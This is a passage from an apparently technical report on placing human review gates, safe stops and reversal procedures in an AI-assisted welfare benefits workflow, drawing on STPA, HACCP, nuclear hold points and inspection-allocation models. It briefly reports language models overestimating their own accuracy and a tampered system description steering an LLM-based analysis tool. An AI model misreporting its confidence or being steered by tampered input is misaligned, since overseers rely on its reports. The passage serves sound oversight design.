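The result depends on question 3, which is easy to answer carelessly. Cooking kills salmonella whether or not the cook knows it is there, but a review at step 4 catches a misread payslip only if the caseworker looks at the payslip. An office that answered "yes" because a person signs at the end could drop its earlier check and have no effective check in its place.

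Which step is a critical control point also depends on the hazard. Among the 800 cases that are not adverse, a misread bonus can make an award too low. Nobody routinely reviews those awards at step 4, so no later step will catch the mistake, and step 2 becomes a critical control point. If the hazard is that the payment program stops a payment without a caseworker's confirmation, the critical control point is step 6, where the program can check for that confirmation.

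### Critical limits and what happens when they fail

A critical control point needs a critical limit, a measurable or observable value that separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. For cooking, this is usually a temperature held for a certain time, and the business needs scientific evidence that it is enough. In a payslip review, "the caseworker clicked approve" would be an easy limit to observe, but careless reviews would also meet it. A better limit might require her to open every payslip and enter her own monthly total, which must be within €50 of the software's. The office would still need evidence that reviews meeting this limit catch most misread payslips.

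Monitoring has to detect a missed limit early enough for the affected food to be set aside. The business must also write its corrective actions in advance. These bring the process back under control, keep suspect food away from consumers and deal with the cause.

Suppose the screen that displays payslips stops working at 16:00, the caseworkers carry on without it, and the team leader notices at 18:00. The four caseworkers could have confirmed 60 adverse decisions by then, and the office would have to hold all 60 and review them again with the payslips. If the team leader had checked the screen every 15 minutes, fewer than ten would need a second review. An ordinary instruction to "monitor the system" doesn't specify how often to check, even though this affects how many people a failure can harm.

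### Hold points in nuclear quality assurance

Builders of US nuclear plants sometimes have to stop at a "hold point" and wait for an inspector. For example, an inspector might need to see the steel reinforcement in a wall before workers cover it with concrete. Under Criterion X of Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations (full text on eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations), work may not continue past a mandatory hold point without the consent of a designated representative, and the project's documents must identify the specific point. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a nearly identical provision in its rules on storing spent nuclear fuel.

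Criterion X does not specify where hold points should go, so the office would have to use STPA, HACCP or some other analysis to place them. The rule does prevent a check from being left as a general intention. "Staff review refusals before they go out" could describe almost any practice, but with "No adverse notice leaves until the caseworker named on the rota has consented", the caseworkers, the software supplier and an auditor all know exactly where the workflow has to stop.

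Other parts of Appendix B make it harder to pass a hold point by accident or under pressure:

- **A separate inspector.** The person who inspects the work must not be the one who did it. People in quality assurance also need enough independence from cost and schedule, which a caseworker lacks if her manager rates her on how many cases she closes.
- **A visible status.** Stamps, tags or labels show which items have passed inspection, so that nobody skips one by mistake. The payment program could do something similar by refusing to carry out any stop that lacks a record of consent.
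- **Indirect control.** If direct inspection is impossible, the organisation must monitor the methods, equipment and people instead. This suits the fraud score, which no caseworker can check by hand. The office can instead monitor how the model performs and who changes it.

The requirement for a separate inspector is hard for the office to meet. A caseworker could independently inspect decisions made by the software, but the allocation table has caseworkers decide adverse cases themselves, so a colleague would have to inspect those decisions. After 200 first reviews, the four caseworkers have time for only 40 more reviews.

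In July, NRC (2026) proposed letting US nuclear licensees choose a new, internationally aligned quality assurance framework as an alternative to Appendix B.

The closest equivalent for AI is a set of design criteria in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025). It calls for mandatory review gates before high-risk actions and for approval from several qualified people above a risk threshold. Reviewers would see the inputs, the system's reasoning and the alternatives, and the system would record who decided what and when. The paper proposes these gates but does not test whether they work. An organisation would also need some kind of hazard analysis to decide which actions count as high-risk.

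### Where the methods agree and disagree

| Possible point | STPA | HACCP | Hold-point rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2 | Check unexplained jumps in income | Check cases that nobody reviews later | Binding if the office names it |
| After step 4, before the notice | Confirm adverse decisions | Confirm adverse decisions against the payslips | Binding if the office names it |
| At step 6 | Require a confirmed decision before a stop | Require a confirmed decision before a stop | Block any case without a record of consent |
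| After step 6 | Find and restore wrongly stopped payments | No critical control point, but a recall procedure | No |

STPA and HACCP both lead to a gate for adverse decisions after step 4. Laws on adverse outcomes also tend to require a person there, which is some reassurance that they require one at the right point.

Under HACCP's third question, a business can pass over a step if a later one will deal with the hazard, but analysts using STPA cannot dismiss an unsafe action on the grounds that a later safeguard exists. HACCP therefore saves work but depends heavily on the last check, while STPA tends to produce more constraints than four caseworkers could enforce by themselves.

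This office would do better to keep both checks but automate most of the earlier one. Software can compare all 1,000 income figures with last month's and send unusual ones to a caseworker. That protects the 800 claimants whose decisions nobody reviews, and gives the other 200 some protection if a caseworker skips the payslip. It won't help new claimants, who have no figure from last month, or those whose payslips the software misreads the same way every month.

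### Harms that have no safe temperature

It is harder to set a measurable limit for wrongful decisions than for the temperature of cooked chicken. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) tested STPA on a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automated insulin system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. It found that STPA's main concepts and steps apply to AI but need adapting. STPA was developed around technologies such as aircraft, where people agree that a crash is unsafe. Harms from AI are more varied, and people disagree about which outcomes are acceptable.

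This is a particular problem for HACCP because its decision tree relies on an "acceptable level". Suppose ten of the day's 200 adverse decisions are wrong and the review catches nine. The office might consider one mistake acceptable, but the tenth claimant has the same right to her benefit as the other nine. The office can use a hazard analysis to see how that mistake would reach her, but whether to tolerate it is a legal and political question on which she and the office may well disagree.

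Some harms are visible only when cases are compared. If the fraud score flags people from one district twice as often as equally honest people elsewhere, each referral may still look reasonable to the caseworker who handles it. An analyst using STPA can treat unfairness as a loss and make someone responsible for comparing results across districts. HACCP's decision tree follows one item through a series of steps and has no obvious place for such a comparison.

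### Hazards that nobody lists

A hazard analysis can protect only against the harms the analysts think of. The *STPA Handbook* says the four kinds of unsafe control action are a complete set, but analysts may still not imagine every context in which a command does harm. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal way to write the causal scenarios, partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This should help with causes of known hazards, but it is less likely to help with hazards the office never listed.

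Bringing in outsiders can help with that. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use when deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules drawn from the written law, and the caseworkers make the final decision. Eight people from the municipality, civil society organisations and ombudsmen's offices took part in the study, which included workshops to map the system. The researchers used the maps for an STPA.

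The participants' contributions revealed hazards that the register alone would not have shown: denial of eligibility, worsening system performance, and people being unable to contest wrongful decisions. The last is the most telling because it can arise even if the tool works exactly as its developers intended. However, the group had only eight people, and the study involved organisations that speak for claimants rather than claimants themselves. Someone who has lost a benefit might have named other hazards, such as a phone line that closes before she finishes work.

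STPA also takes a lot of expert time, so analysts may be tempted to give the work to a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that does this and applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards include an unlogged model call, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed while validation errors remain unresolved. The last hazard could easily occur in the benefits office too. Software might flag an income figure that looks wrong and still send the notice, because nobody required the warning to be resolved first.

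### When the check causes the harm

Adding a person changes the control structure, so the analysts have to repeat the STPA with that person in it. A caseworker at a gate can refuse a valid claim, approve a bad refusal or fail to decide in time. If the office adds one check after step 2 and another after step 4, each reviewer may assume that the other has read the payslip. The *STPA Handbook* describes this kind of diffusion of responsibility as a risk when several controllers act on the same process in parallel.

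Delay is the most predictable of these new hazards. In the example of the broken payslip screen, the caseworkers at 18:00 have 60 cases to review again and another 140 still waiting. They can finish 120 of these 200 by 22:00, leaving 80 without a proper decision. If the payment program stops payment when a decision is missing, some entitled claimants will lose their money because of a review meant to protect them. If it continues existing payments until someone decides, those claimants will be paid as usual, but new applicants among the 80 will still have to wait.

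## Response time, reversal and safe stops

A hazard analysis can put a check at the right step and still leave the caseworker too little time to carry it out. Engineers in chemical and nuclear plants test for this by comparing the time a person needs with the time the process allows. For an intervention point, the test is:

**notice + understand + decide + act + halt < time available**

| Term | What it measures | For a wrongly stopped payment |
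|---|---|---|
| Notice | From the first sign of a problem until someone attends to it | The case's wait in a caseworker's queue |
| Understand | Working out what has gone wrong | Comparing the payslip with the income figure |
| Decide | Choosing what to do | Choosing to confirm or cancel the stop |
| Act | Giving the command | Entering the cancellation |
| Halt | From the command until the process has responded | The payment program taking the stop off its list |
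| Time available | From the first sign until the point of no return | From 16:00 to 22:00 |

The point of no return is the last moment at which someone can still prevent an action or fully reverse it.

"Halt" is easy to leave out because the caseworker has finished her part by then. The OPC Foundation defines *safety function response time* for industrial networks as the worst-case time until the equipment reaches its safe state, assuming something has gone wrong along the way.

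### Process safety time

The idea of a time available to respond comes from industries such as oil refining. IEC 61511, their standard for automatic safety systems, calls it process safety time, which is the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't operate.

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, first estimate how long an operator has to respond to an alarm. They divide the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by how fast the process is moving towards that limit. In the chemical plant they studied, an alarm sounds when gas leaving a compressor reaches 80°C, and the compressor's limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an illustrative rate), the operator would have ten minutes.

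EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarms, recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond when a plant relies on an alarm as a separate layer of protection. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults, all of which left much less time, and concluded that the alarms would not be effective as safety layers. A plant needs an automatic shutdown for faults that fast.

ISA, the professional body behind the alarm standard ISA-18.2, includes time in its definition of an alarm. *How Much Risk Can Safety Alarms Reduce?*, by Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands, describes an alarm as indicating a condition "requiring a timely response". If a doubtful notice is due to go out at 16:05, a message about it at 16:04 would be useless as an alarm because nobody could respond in time.

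Engineers do not always measure time from the same event. The IEC definition starts at the failure, but Akintoye and Harrow's formula starts at the alarm. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the IEC 61511 committee complained that people often use "process safety time" wrongly, and said the committee was defining a separate term for how fast equipment must respond.

The difference matters in the benefits office. Suppose the software misreads a payslip at 11:00, eleven hours before the payment run. Nothing alerts a caseworker until the adverse decision appears at 16:00, so she has only six hours. The office can count from either time if it uses the same one on both sides of the inequality. Counting from 11:00 then adds five hours to "notice". If software instead flags the jump in income at 11:00, she has all eleven hours before the payment run, and five before the notice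 goes out.

### Time allowances in nuclear plants

The US standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 gave figures for the time operators need to act. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists the allowances from the standard's 1994 edition, where *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as closing a valve.

| Expected frequency of the event | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
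|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 reactor-years | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 reactor-years | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 reactor-years | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

The figures are estimates at the 95% probability level, taken from crews in simulators and pooled across plants for similar tasks. They therefore apply to trained operators with written procedures. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the standard also allowed operators to perform a safety action only where a single wrong manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements.

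Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after the operator learns that a safety system has to operate. Faults that develop faster than that should trigger an automatic response. ONR bases this rule of thumb on the assumption that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when many alarms sound at once and nobody yet understands the situation. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators take.

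For a 1982 estimate, the US NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. It assumed that automated controls would fail once in 10,000. ISA (2016) questions whether a designer could confidently rely on even the 1-in-100 figure.

These numbers don't transfer directly to a benefits office, where a caseworker reading her thirtieth file is more likely to be tired than startled. The office has to measure its own times. That is closer to the approach of the standard's current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track time limits.

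Measurements of response time should cover difficult conditions as well as normal ones. In 1996 the operator of the Salem 2 reactor changed its emergency procedures, assuming crews would have 11.3 minutes to switch over the emergency cooling after a small leak. The NRC found too little evidence that crews could do this in time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close automatically, and the plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure.

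The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, a 2007 guide to responding to fires, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An operator who succeeds once in three attempts has shown that an action is feasible, but it is reliable only if different crews succeed repeatedly under varying conditions. An office that times its best caseworker on a quiet morning has shown only that the action is feasible.

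### The benefits office against the clock

The eight minutes for a review cover understanding the case, deciding and acting. If the payment program also needs ten minutes to pick up a stop request from its queue, a single case needs 18 minutes, and six hours are available.

The last of a caseworker's 50 adverse cases waits in the queue for six hours and 32 minutes before she opens it, so nearly all the time in the inequality is "notice". Because of the ten-minute halt, a review has to finish by 21:50 to affect that night's payments. By then the four caseworkers will have completed 172 reviews, leaving 28 undone. With a fifth caseworker, they could finish all 200 by 21:20.

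Extra caseworkers would not help with the notices, because even one review takes longer than the five minutes before a notice goes out. Only software could act in that time, for example by holding any adverse notice that follows an unexplained jump in income.

### Three remedies and who waits

The office could hold each adverse notice until a caseworker confirms the decision. The other 800 notices would still leave at 16:05. The adverse ones would leave between 16:08 and 22:40, at about 19:24 on average, and a claimant refused by mistake would never receive the refusal. The delay would do little harm, since people would get bad news a few hours later. Holding all 1,000 notices until the reviews were complete would do much more harm, because 800 people would wait all evening to hear that nothing was wrong. Holding the notices would not help the 28 cases that miss the payment deadline.

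Delaying the payment run to 23:00 would give caseworkers time to review those 28 decisions. If ten of the 200 adverse decisions are wrong, as in the earlier example, one or two of the mistakes are among the 28. To catch them, the office would make at least 800 people wait an extra hour for money that nobody disputes.

An hour's delay at night may not harm the 800 people. But if the bank stops accepting payments at 22:30, the delay becomes a day, and some of them will miss a bill. ONR advises checking for such "cliff edge effects", where a slightly longer delay has a much worse result. The office could delay only the 28 cases, but people already receiving a benefit would then miss their usual payment because a caseworker ran out of time.

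The third remedy is to spread the decisions over the day. If the software decided batches of 250 cases at 10:00, 12:00, 14:00 and 16:00, each batch would produce about 50 adverse decisions. The caseworkers would review each batch within 104 minutes and finish the last one by 17:44. If reviews took ten minutes instead of eight, they would still finish at about 18:20.

If the office decides cases early, a claimant whose payslip arrives at 15:00 could lose her benefit at 10:00 for not having sent it. The office should therefore decide early only the cases with complete files, and it might not have many of those by mid-morning. In principle, about 140 complete files at 14:00 would be enough, since they would produce the 28 adverse decisions that caseworkers would not have time to review in the evening. But that plan leaves almost no margin. If each review took ten minutes, caseworkers would miss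 the 21:50 deadline for 32 cases.

Spreading out the decisions doesn't help with the notices, because they would still go out five minutes after each batch. It is therefore best to hold the adverse notices, decide as many complete cases as possible before 16:00, and keep the payment run at 22:00. Nobody waits longer for payment, and most claimants with an adverse decision wait less than two hours for the letter.

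The time required and the time available will both vary from day to day. The NRC has asked experts how to estimate the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The office could do something similar by counting the days on which reviews overran, because reviews could fit the available time on average and still overrun one evening a week.

### Undoing, compensating and neither

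When a check comes too late to stop an action, the office may be able to undo it or may only be able to make up for it. Database designers have worked on this distinction since the 1970s. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) separates actions that a system can undo from "real" actions that it cannot, such as a cash machine paying out. Once a transaction has taken effect, only another transaction, which Gray calls a compensating transaction, can change the result. For example, an employer that underpays someone makes a second payment.

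Colombo and Pace explain in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* that undoing an action leaves no trace of the action or its reversal, whereas compensation leaves both on the record. Compensation also does not necessarily produce the situation that would have existed without the mistake. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) give the example of a customer who returns goods in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. The sale may already have led the shop to order more stock, and the shop has to decide whether to cancel that order too.

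*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The conditions were written for AI agents, but they fit any workflow. At 16:03 all three hold, so a caseworker can undo a refusal by changing it back in the database. By 16:06 the notice has gone out, and she can no longer undo the refusal completely. Restoring a backup would not recall the notice, and it could erase later work, as restoring a saved copy of a file did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. If the office restored its whole database from 16:00, it would lose the payslips that claimants sent in at 18:00.

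In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem applied compensation to long processes. In what they called a saga, designers split the process into smaller transactions and give each one a compensating transaction. If the process fails partway, the system compensates for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. Others can see and use the results of each step before the whole process finishes, just as a claimant at the benefits office can read the notice hours before the payment run.

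A saga for a wrongly stopped payment, discovered after 22:00, might look like this:

| Step to compensate for | Compensation | What it may not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Payment stopped | Pay the missing money | A bill that fell due in the meantime |
| Notice sent | Send a correction | Something the claimant did because of the notice, such as giving up a flat |
| Decision recorded | Record a new decision | Action by another agency that relied on the old one |
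| Income miscalculated | Correct the figure | Nothing outside the office, if it also reruns the later steps |

The reverse order suits the claimant because the money comes first. But an office that stops after the first row will make the same mistake next month, because its records will still contain the wrong income figure.

There are some harms that neither method can remedy. Paying arrears doesn't make up for the meals a family skipped, and the money may come too late to prevent an eviction. The office doesn't know when each claimant's rent is due, so it should treat 22:00 as the point of no return for every claimant, even though some could wait a day without harm.

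Designers of AI agents have taken up the same ideas. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that logs an agent's actions and compensates for them in reverse order when a task fails. A survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered included some way to reverse actions, and even fewer included a way to reverse effects outside the system, such as payments.

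### Three ways to stop a machine

Stopping the system is the other way to limit a mistake, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a stop leave the system in a safe state. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robots. The last column of the table applies them by analogy to the payment run.

| Category | What happens to the machine | What would happen to the payment run |
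|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its power is cut at once | Staff kill the program |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | The program finishes the current payment, records which cases remain and shuts down |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power | The program finishes the current payment and pauses, ready to release others |

A second standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stop devices. According to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*, the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. wenglor's *Stop Category* states that an emergency stop can be category 0 or 1 but not 2.

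Suppose the payment run takes five minutes and the team leader stops it after two. The program has dealt with 400 cases, and about 480 of the remaining 600 are people whose payments nobody meant to stop. If she killed the program, she also might not know whether the 401st payment had gone out, and running it again could pay that person twice. Gray's principle of atomicity helps here because it requires each payment to happen either completely or not at all.

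A category 2 stop can be the benefits office's best option in an emergency. If the decisions are wrong but the payment program works, staff can pause the run and release the undisputed payments. If the program is sending money to the wrong accounts, they should shut it down, and killing it may be worth the confusion. Five minutes is very little time for a person to notice and understand either problem, so the program should pause by itself if, for example, it finds 400 stops on its list instead of the usual 200 or so.

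### A safe state for the benefits office

ONR accepts that a crane driver may need less than 30 minutes to respond to a fault, partly because the right action is always to stop the crane. The benefits office has no equivalent, because people need its payments to continue. For this office, a safe state could be one in which all of the following are true:

- People who already receive a benefit get their usual payment.
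- New applicants in urgent need can get an emergency advance from a caseworker.
- No adverse notice leaves the office.
- Claimants' deadlines are on hold, so that no application closes because a payslip is sitting unread.
- Every case has a record showing whether it is paid, unpaid or undecided.

The payment program needs its own copy of the last amount paid to each claimant so that it can still make the usual payments on the day the AI fails.

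Much of the cost falls on public funds. Suppose the 200 adverse decisions would each have ended a monthly payment of €600, and 190 of them were correct. Continuing all 200 payments for a month would give €114,000 to people who were not entitled to it, to protect ten who were. The office could ask for the money back, but some people will have spent it, and recovering it could cause hardship too. The cost is easier to justify when the decisions are on hold for one evening than for a month.

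The state also becomes less safe the longer it lasts. With the software off, 1,000 new cases still arrive each day. Four caseworkers can decide at most 240 of them, even if deciding a case from scratch takes no longer than reviewing one, so the backlog grows by at least 760 a day. Existing claimants would still be paid, but new applicants would soon wait weeks for a first decision, with only an emergency advance to live on.

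## Dividing limited review capacity among steps

Four caseworkers can review 240 cases a day, so the office has to decide where in the workflow those reviews are most useful. Factories face the same choice with their inspectors. An inspector early in a production line can remove a faulty part before more work is wasted on it, but can't catch faults that later machines introduce. Operations researchers call this choice inspection allocation, and since the 1960s they have treated it as an optimisation problem in which the goal is to find the plan with the lowest expected cost.

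### What a plan costs

The calculation needs four figures for each step i: the error rate pᵢ, the cost cᵢ of reviewing one case, the probability dᵢ that a reviewer detects an error, and the cost rᵢ of correcting it at that point. It also needs L, the cost of an error that passes every check. If n cases go through and reviewers look at a share xᵢ of them after step i, the number of errors left is

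**qᵢ = (qᵢ₋₁ + n·pᵢ) × (1 − dᵢ·xᵢ)**

and the expected cost of the whole plan is

**Σ xᵢ·[n·cᵢ + rᵢ·dᵢ·(qᵢ₋₁ + n·pᵢ)] + L·q(end)**

The sum covers reviewing and correcting at each step, and the last term covers the errors nobody caught. This simple version assumes that each case has at most one error and that reviewers never change a correct figure.

The number of possible sets of checkpoints grows from 64 in a six-step workflow to over a billion in a 30-step one. Dynamic programming avoids listing them all by working backwards. It finds the best choice at the last checkpoint for each number of errors that might reach it, then moves back one step and uses those results to compare the choices there. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006), which followed a 1986 survey by Raz, found that 23 of 58 papers on inspection used this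 method.

*A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968) solves the same problem by finding a shortest route. Each possible checkpoint is a point on the route, and the distance between two points is the cost of running the steps between them unchecked and then inspecting at the second. The shortest route from start to finish is the cheapest plan.

### The calculation for the benefits office

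Suppose step 2 miscalculates income in 20 of the day's 1,000 cases. In 16 of them it overstates the income, which leads to an adverse decision. In the other four it understates the income, so the claimant gets too much. A reviewer detects 70% of errors. (These figures replace the earlier, rougher ones of ten wrong adverse decisions and nine caught.)

A review takes eight minutes and costs €6 at €45 an hour. Correcting an error takes two minutes after step 2 but 12 minutes after step 4, because someone has to rerun the score and the decision. Suppose also that a wrongful adverse decision costs €600 and an overpayment €200.

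| Plan | Reviews a day | Errors left | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 20 | €10,400 |
| All cases after step 2 | 1,000 | 6 | €9,141 |
| Adverse decisions after step 4 | 200 | 8.8 | €4,981 |
| Both | 1,189 | 2.6 | €8,288 |

The analysis works backwards, starting with the review after step 4, which saves money with or without an earlier review. With that review in place, checking every income figure after step 2 would add €3,307 a day to costs. It would prevent about six more errors, but at these prices that does not justify the extra reviews.

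### Why the answer is often all or nothing

In 1964 Lindsay and Bishop showed in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* that the cheapest plan is an "extreme-point solution", inspecting either every item or none at each step. Two years later, White's *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* reached the same result, under certain conditions, for inspectors who replace faulty items instead of scrapping them. If costs are proportional to the number of items inspected and nothing distinguishes one item from another, each inspection at a step has the same expected benefit and cost, so either all of them are worth doing or none are.

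At the last checkpoint, reviewing a case pays if c is less than d × p × (L − r), where p is now the share of arriving cases with an error. That share is 8% among the 200 adverse decisions, so reviewing them pays if an error costs more than about €116. Among the other 800 cases it is 0.5%, so an error would have to cost more than €1,723. A one-time overpayment of €200 is well below that. But if the office overpays someone by €200 a month and nobody notices for a year, the loss is €2,400, and reviewing the other 800 cases also pays.

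The office would then need 17 caseworkers. The all-or-nothing result doesn't hold for a fixed staff, because reviewing the 200 adverse decisions leaves capacity for 40 more reviews, enough for only a twentieth of the other cases. White's later paper, *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort*, has a separate model for limited inspection effort.

Lindsay and Bishop also assumed that inspectors make no mistakes, as did more than half of the papers that Mandroli and colleagues surveyed. Eppen and Hurst's *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) allowed for inspectors' mistakes. It found that the best policy was usually still to inspect on one side of a threshold and not on the other, but there were exceptions. A rule such as "review once errors pass 3%" may therefore be the wrong kind of rule for an office in some cases.

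### How to use 240 reviews

If the caseworkers review 240 random cases after step 2, they will see 4.8 of the 20 errors and catch about 3.4. If they instead review all 200 adverse decisions after step 4, they will see 16 errors and catch about 11.2, with 40 reviews to spare. This assumes the office decides enough cases early for the reviews to finish in time. The later reviews catch more errors because the decision step separates out the adverse cases, which make up 20% of the files but contain 80% of the errors.

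Correcting an error early still takes ten minutes less than correcting it late. But random early reviews take 571 minutes per error caught, compared with 143 for reviews of adverse decisions. Random early reviews would take less time per error overall only if a late correction took over seven hours longer than an early one. This comparison applies only if the office holds the notice until the review is done.

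Caseworkers who review only adverse decisions will miss the four errors that favour the applicant. These errors can harm her too, because the office may ask for the money back months later. If caseworkers use the 40 spare reviews on random cases among the 800, they will catch one of these errors about every seven working days.

A second review of 40 of the confirmed adverse decisions would catch more, about 0.7 errors a day, if the second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's. Each reviewer misses 30% of errors, so together they would miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and detect 91%. But if both always miss the same errors, for example because of a blurred scan or a plausible-looking total, the second reviewer catches nothing new and detection stays at 70%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, detection is about 80%.

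Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, finds a similar limit for repeated runs of an AI system from the same starting point. If the outcomes have a correlation of ρ, any number of runs is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent runs, or two when ρ is 0.5. The office could make its second reviewer more independent by giving her the payslip without the software's figure or her colleague's conclusion.

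### Triggers for single cases

Software can also pick out individual cases for review, using triggers such as low confidence, an unusual input or high stakes.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a confidence threshold of **1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)**. The software should pass a case to a person whenever its chance of being right is below this threshold. With a €6 review and a €600 error, the threshold is 99%. The formula assumes that the person corrects every mistake. If she corrects only 70%, the threshold drops to about 98.6% because reviews are worth less.

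The software also needs an accurate estimate of its chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions taken from human records, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and asked them to act or escalate. Two models tended to act once they were about 54% likely to be right, while four tended to escalate until that likelihood was at least 91%. In 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy.

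Training helped a great deal. After one small model was trained to calculate expected costs, it made the right choice in nearly every test, as long as the prompt included how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it made up an accuracy figure and was right about 84% of the time. None of the eight models is among today's best, but even a better model would need evidence of how often it errs on this office's payslips.

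A system can send unusual inputs to a person for review rather than rely on confidence alone. *HIRA* (2026) describes a system for classifying documents in regulated industries. For each new document, the system retrieves similar labeled documents, and a language model then chooses a label. A person reviews the document if the model's confidence is low or if none of the retrieved documents has the chosen label.

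*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse. A rule to review every adverse decision follows this approach, and it applies regardless of the software's confidence level.

Triggers can make early reviews worthwhile. Suppose software flags 60 income figures after step 2 because they differ sharply from last month's, and 40 of those 60 cases are heading for adverse decisions. The 60 figures include 12 of the 20 errors, of which ten would lead to adverse decisions and two favour the claimant. Reviewing the 60 early and the other 160 adverse decisions later takes 220 reviews and catches 12.6 errors, 8.4 of them before they affect a decision. However, nobody has checked how step 4 applied the rules in the flagged cases. About 33 of those would still end in adverse decisions, and the office has only 20 reviews left for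 them.

A reviewer's workload also depends on whether a trigger applies to a whole case or to one item in it. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) tested language models on about 7,000 fields from 200 applications and found that 76% of the checks needed no human intervention. That leaves about eight fields per application, so a reviewer may still have to open nearly every application.

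### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold accounts for how good the software is, but not for whether a person would do better. If caseworkers also misread a certain kind of foreign payslip, sending it to them wastes a review. In research on "learning to defer", a system learns when to decide by itself and when to delegate to a human expert. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces this research to papers by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

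Most of these systems learn from a fixed set of past cases with known answers, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). A benefits office rarely has such a set, because it learns the right answer mainly for cases that someone reviewed or a claimant challenged. Its records therefore make unreviewed decisions look better than they are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* addresses part of this problem with a system that learns while it runs. The system receives delayed feedback on only the cases it defers, and its experts have limited capacity. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy vary with the work a person has already done and sets upper and lower limits on each person's workload.

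A person's correction can also be right without improving the decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by how much a reader's likely input would improve the decision. For example, if a flat-rate benefit has an income limit of €1,500, correcting a claimant's income from €900 to €950 does not change what she receives.

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculate review value by multiplying the risk of an error by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then dividing by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value selected about the same number of wrong answers. But ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that the reviewer could fix, while ranking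 by review value selected about 102, which reduced the share of wrong answers left uncorrected from 88% to 72%.

No people took part, and fixed rules determined which errors counted as repairable. The ranking also left more severe errors unreviewed, including every answer in one run that overstated the scope of its evidence. A benefits office that adopted this ranking might correct many misread payslips but never reach the claimant whose self-employed income is hard to establish, even though she may need a caseworker most.

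### Placing reviews in AI workflows

Since 2025, researchers have applied similar calculations to AI agents. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, minimise the time a person needs to get a task done correctly. For each pair of possible checkpoints, their model adds up:

- the time to confirm the result at the second checkpoint
- if it is right, the shortest expected time for the rest of the task
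- if it is wrong, the time to find the first error, correct it, redo the steps from there and finish the task, weighted by where that error is likely to be

A dynamic program then works backwards to choose the checkpoints. In one example, five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and all the times are equal. Once the user has verified step 1, the program puts checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

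Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. About 81% of participants preferred intermediate checks. These checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The agents were built to succeed at 87.5% to 93% of steps, so a more reliable workflow would gain less. Their model accounts only for time, and Zhou and colleagues suggest exploring mandatory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy.

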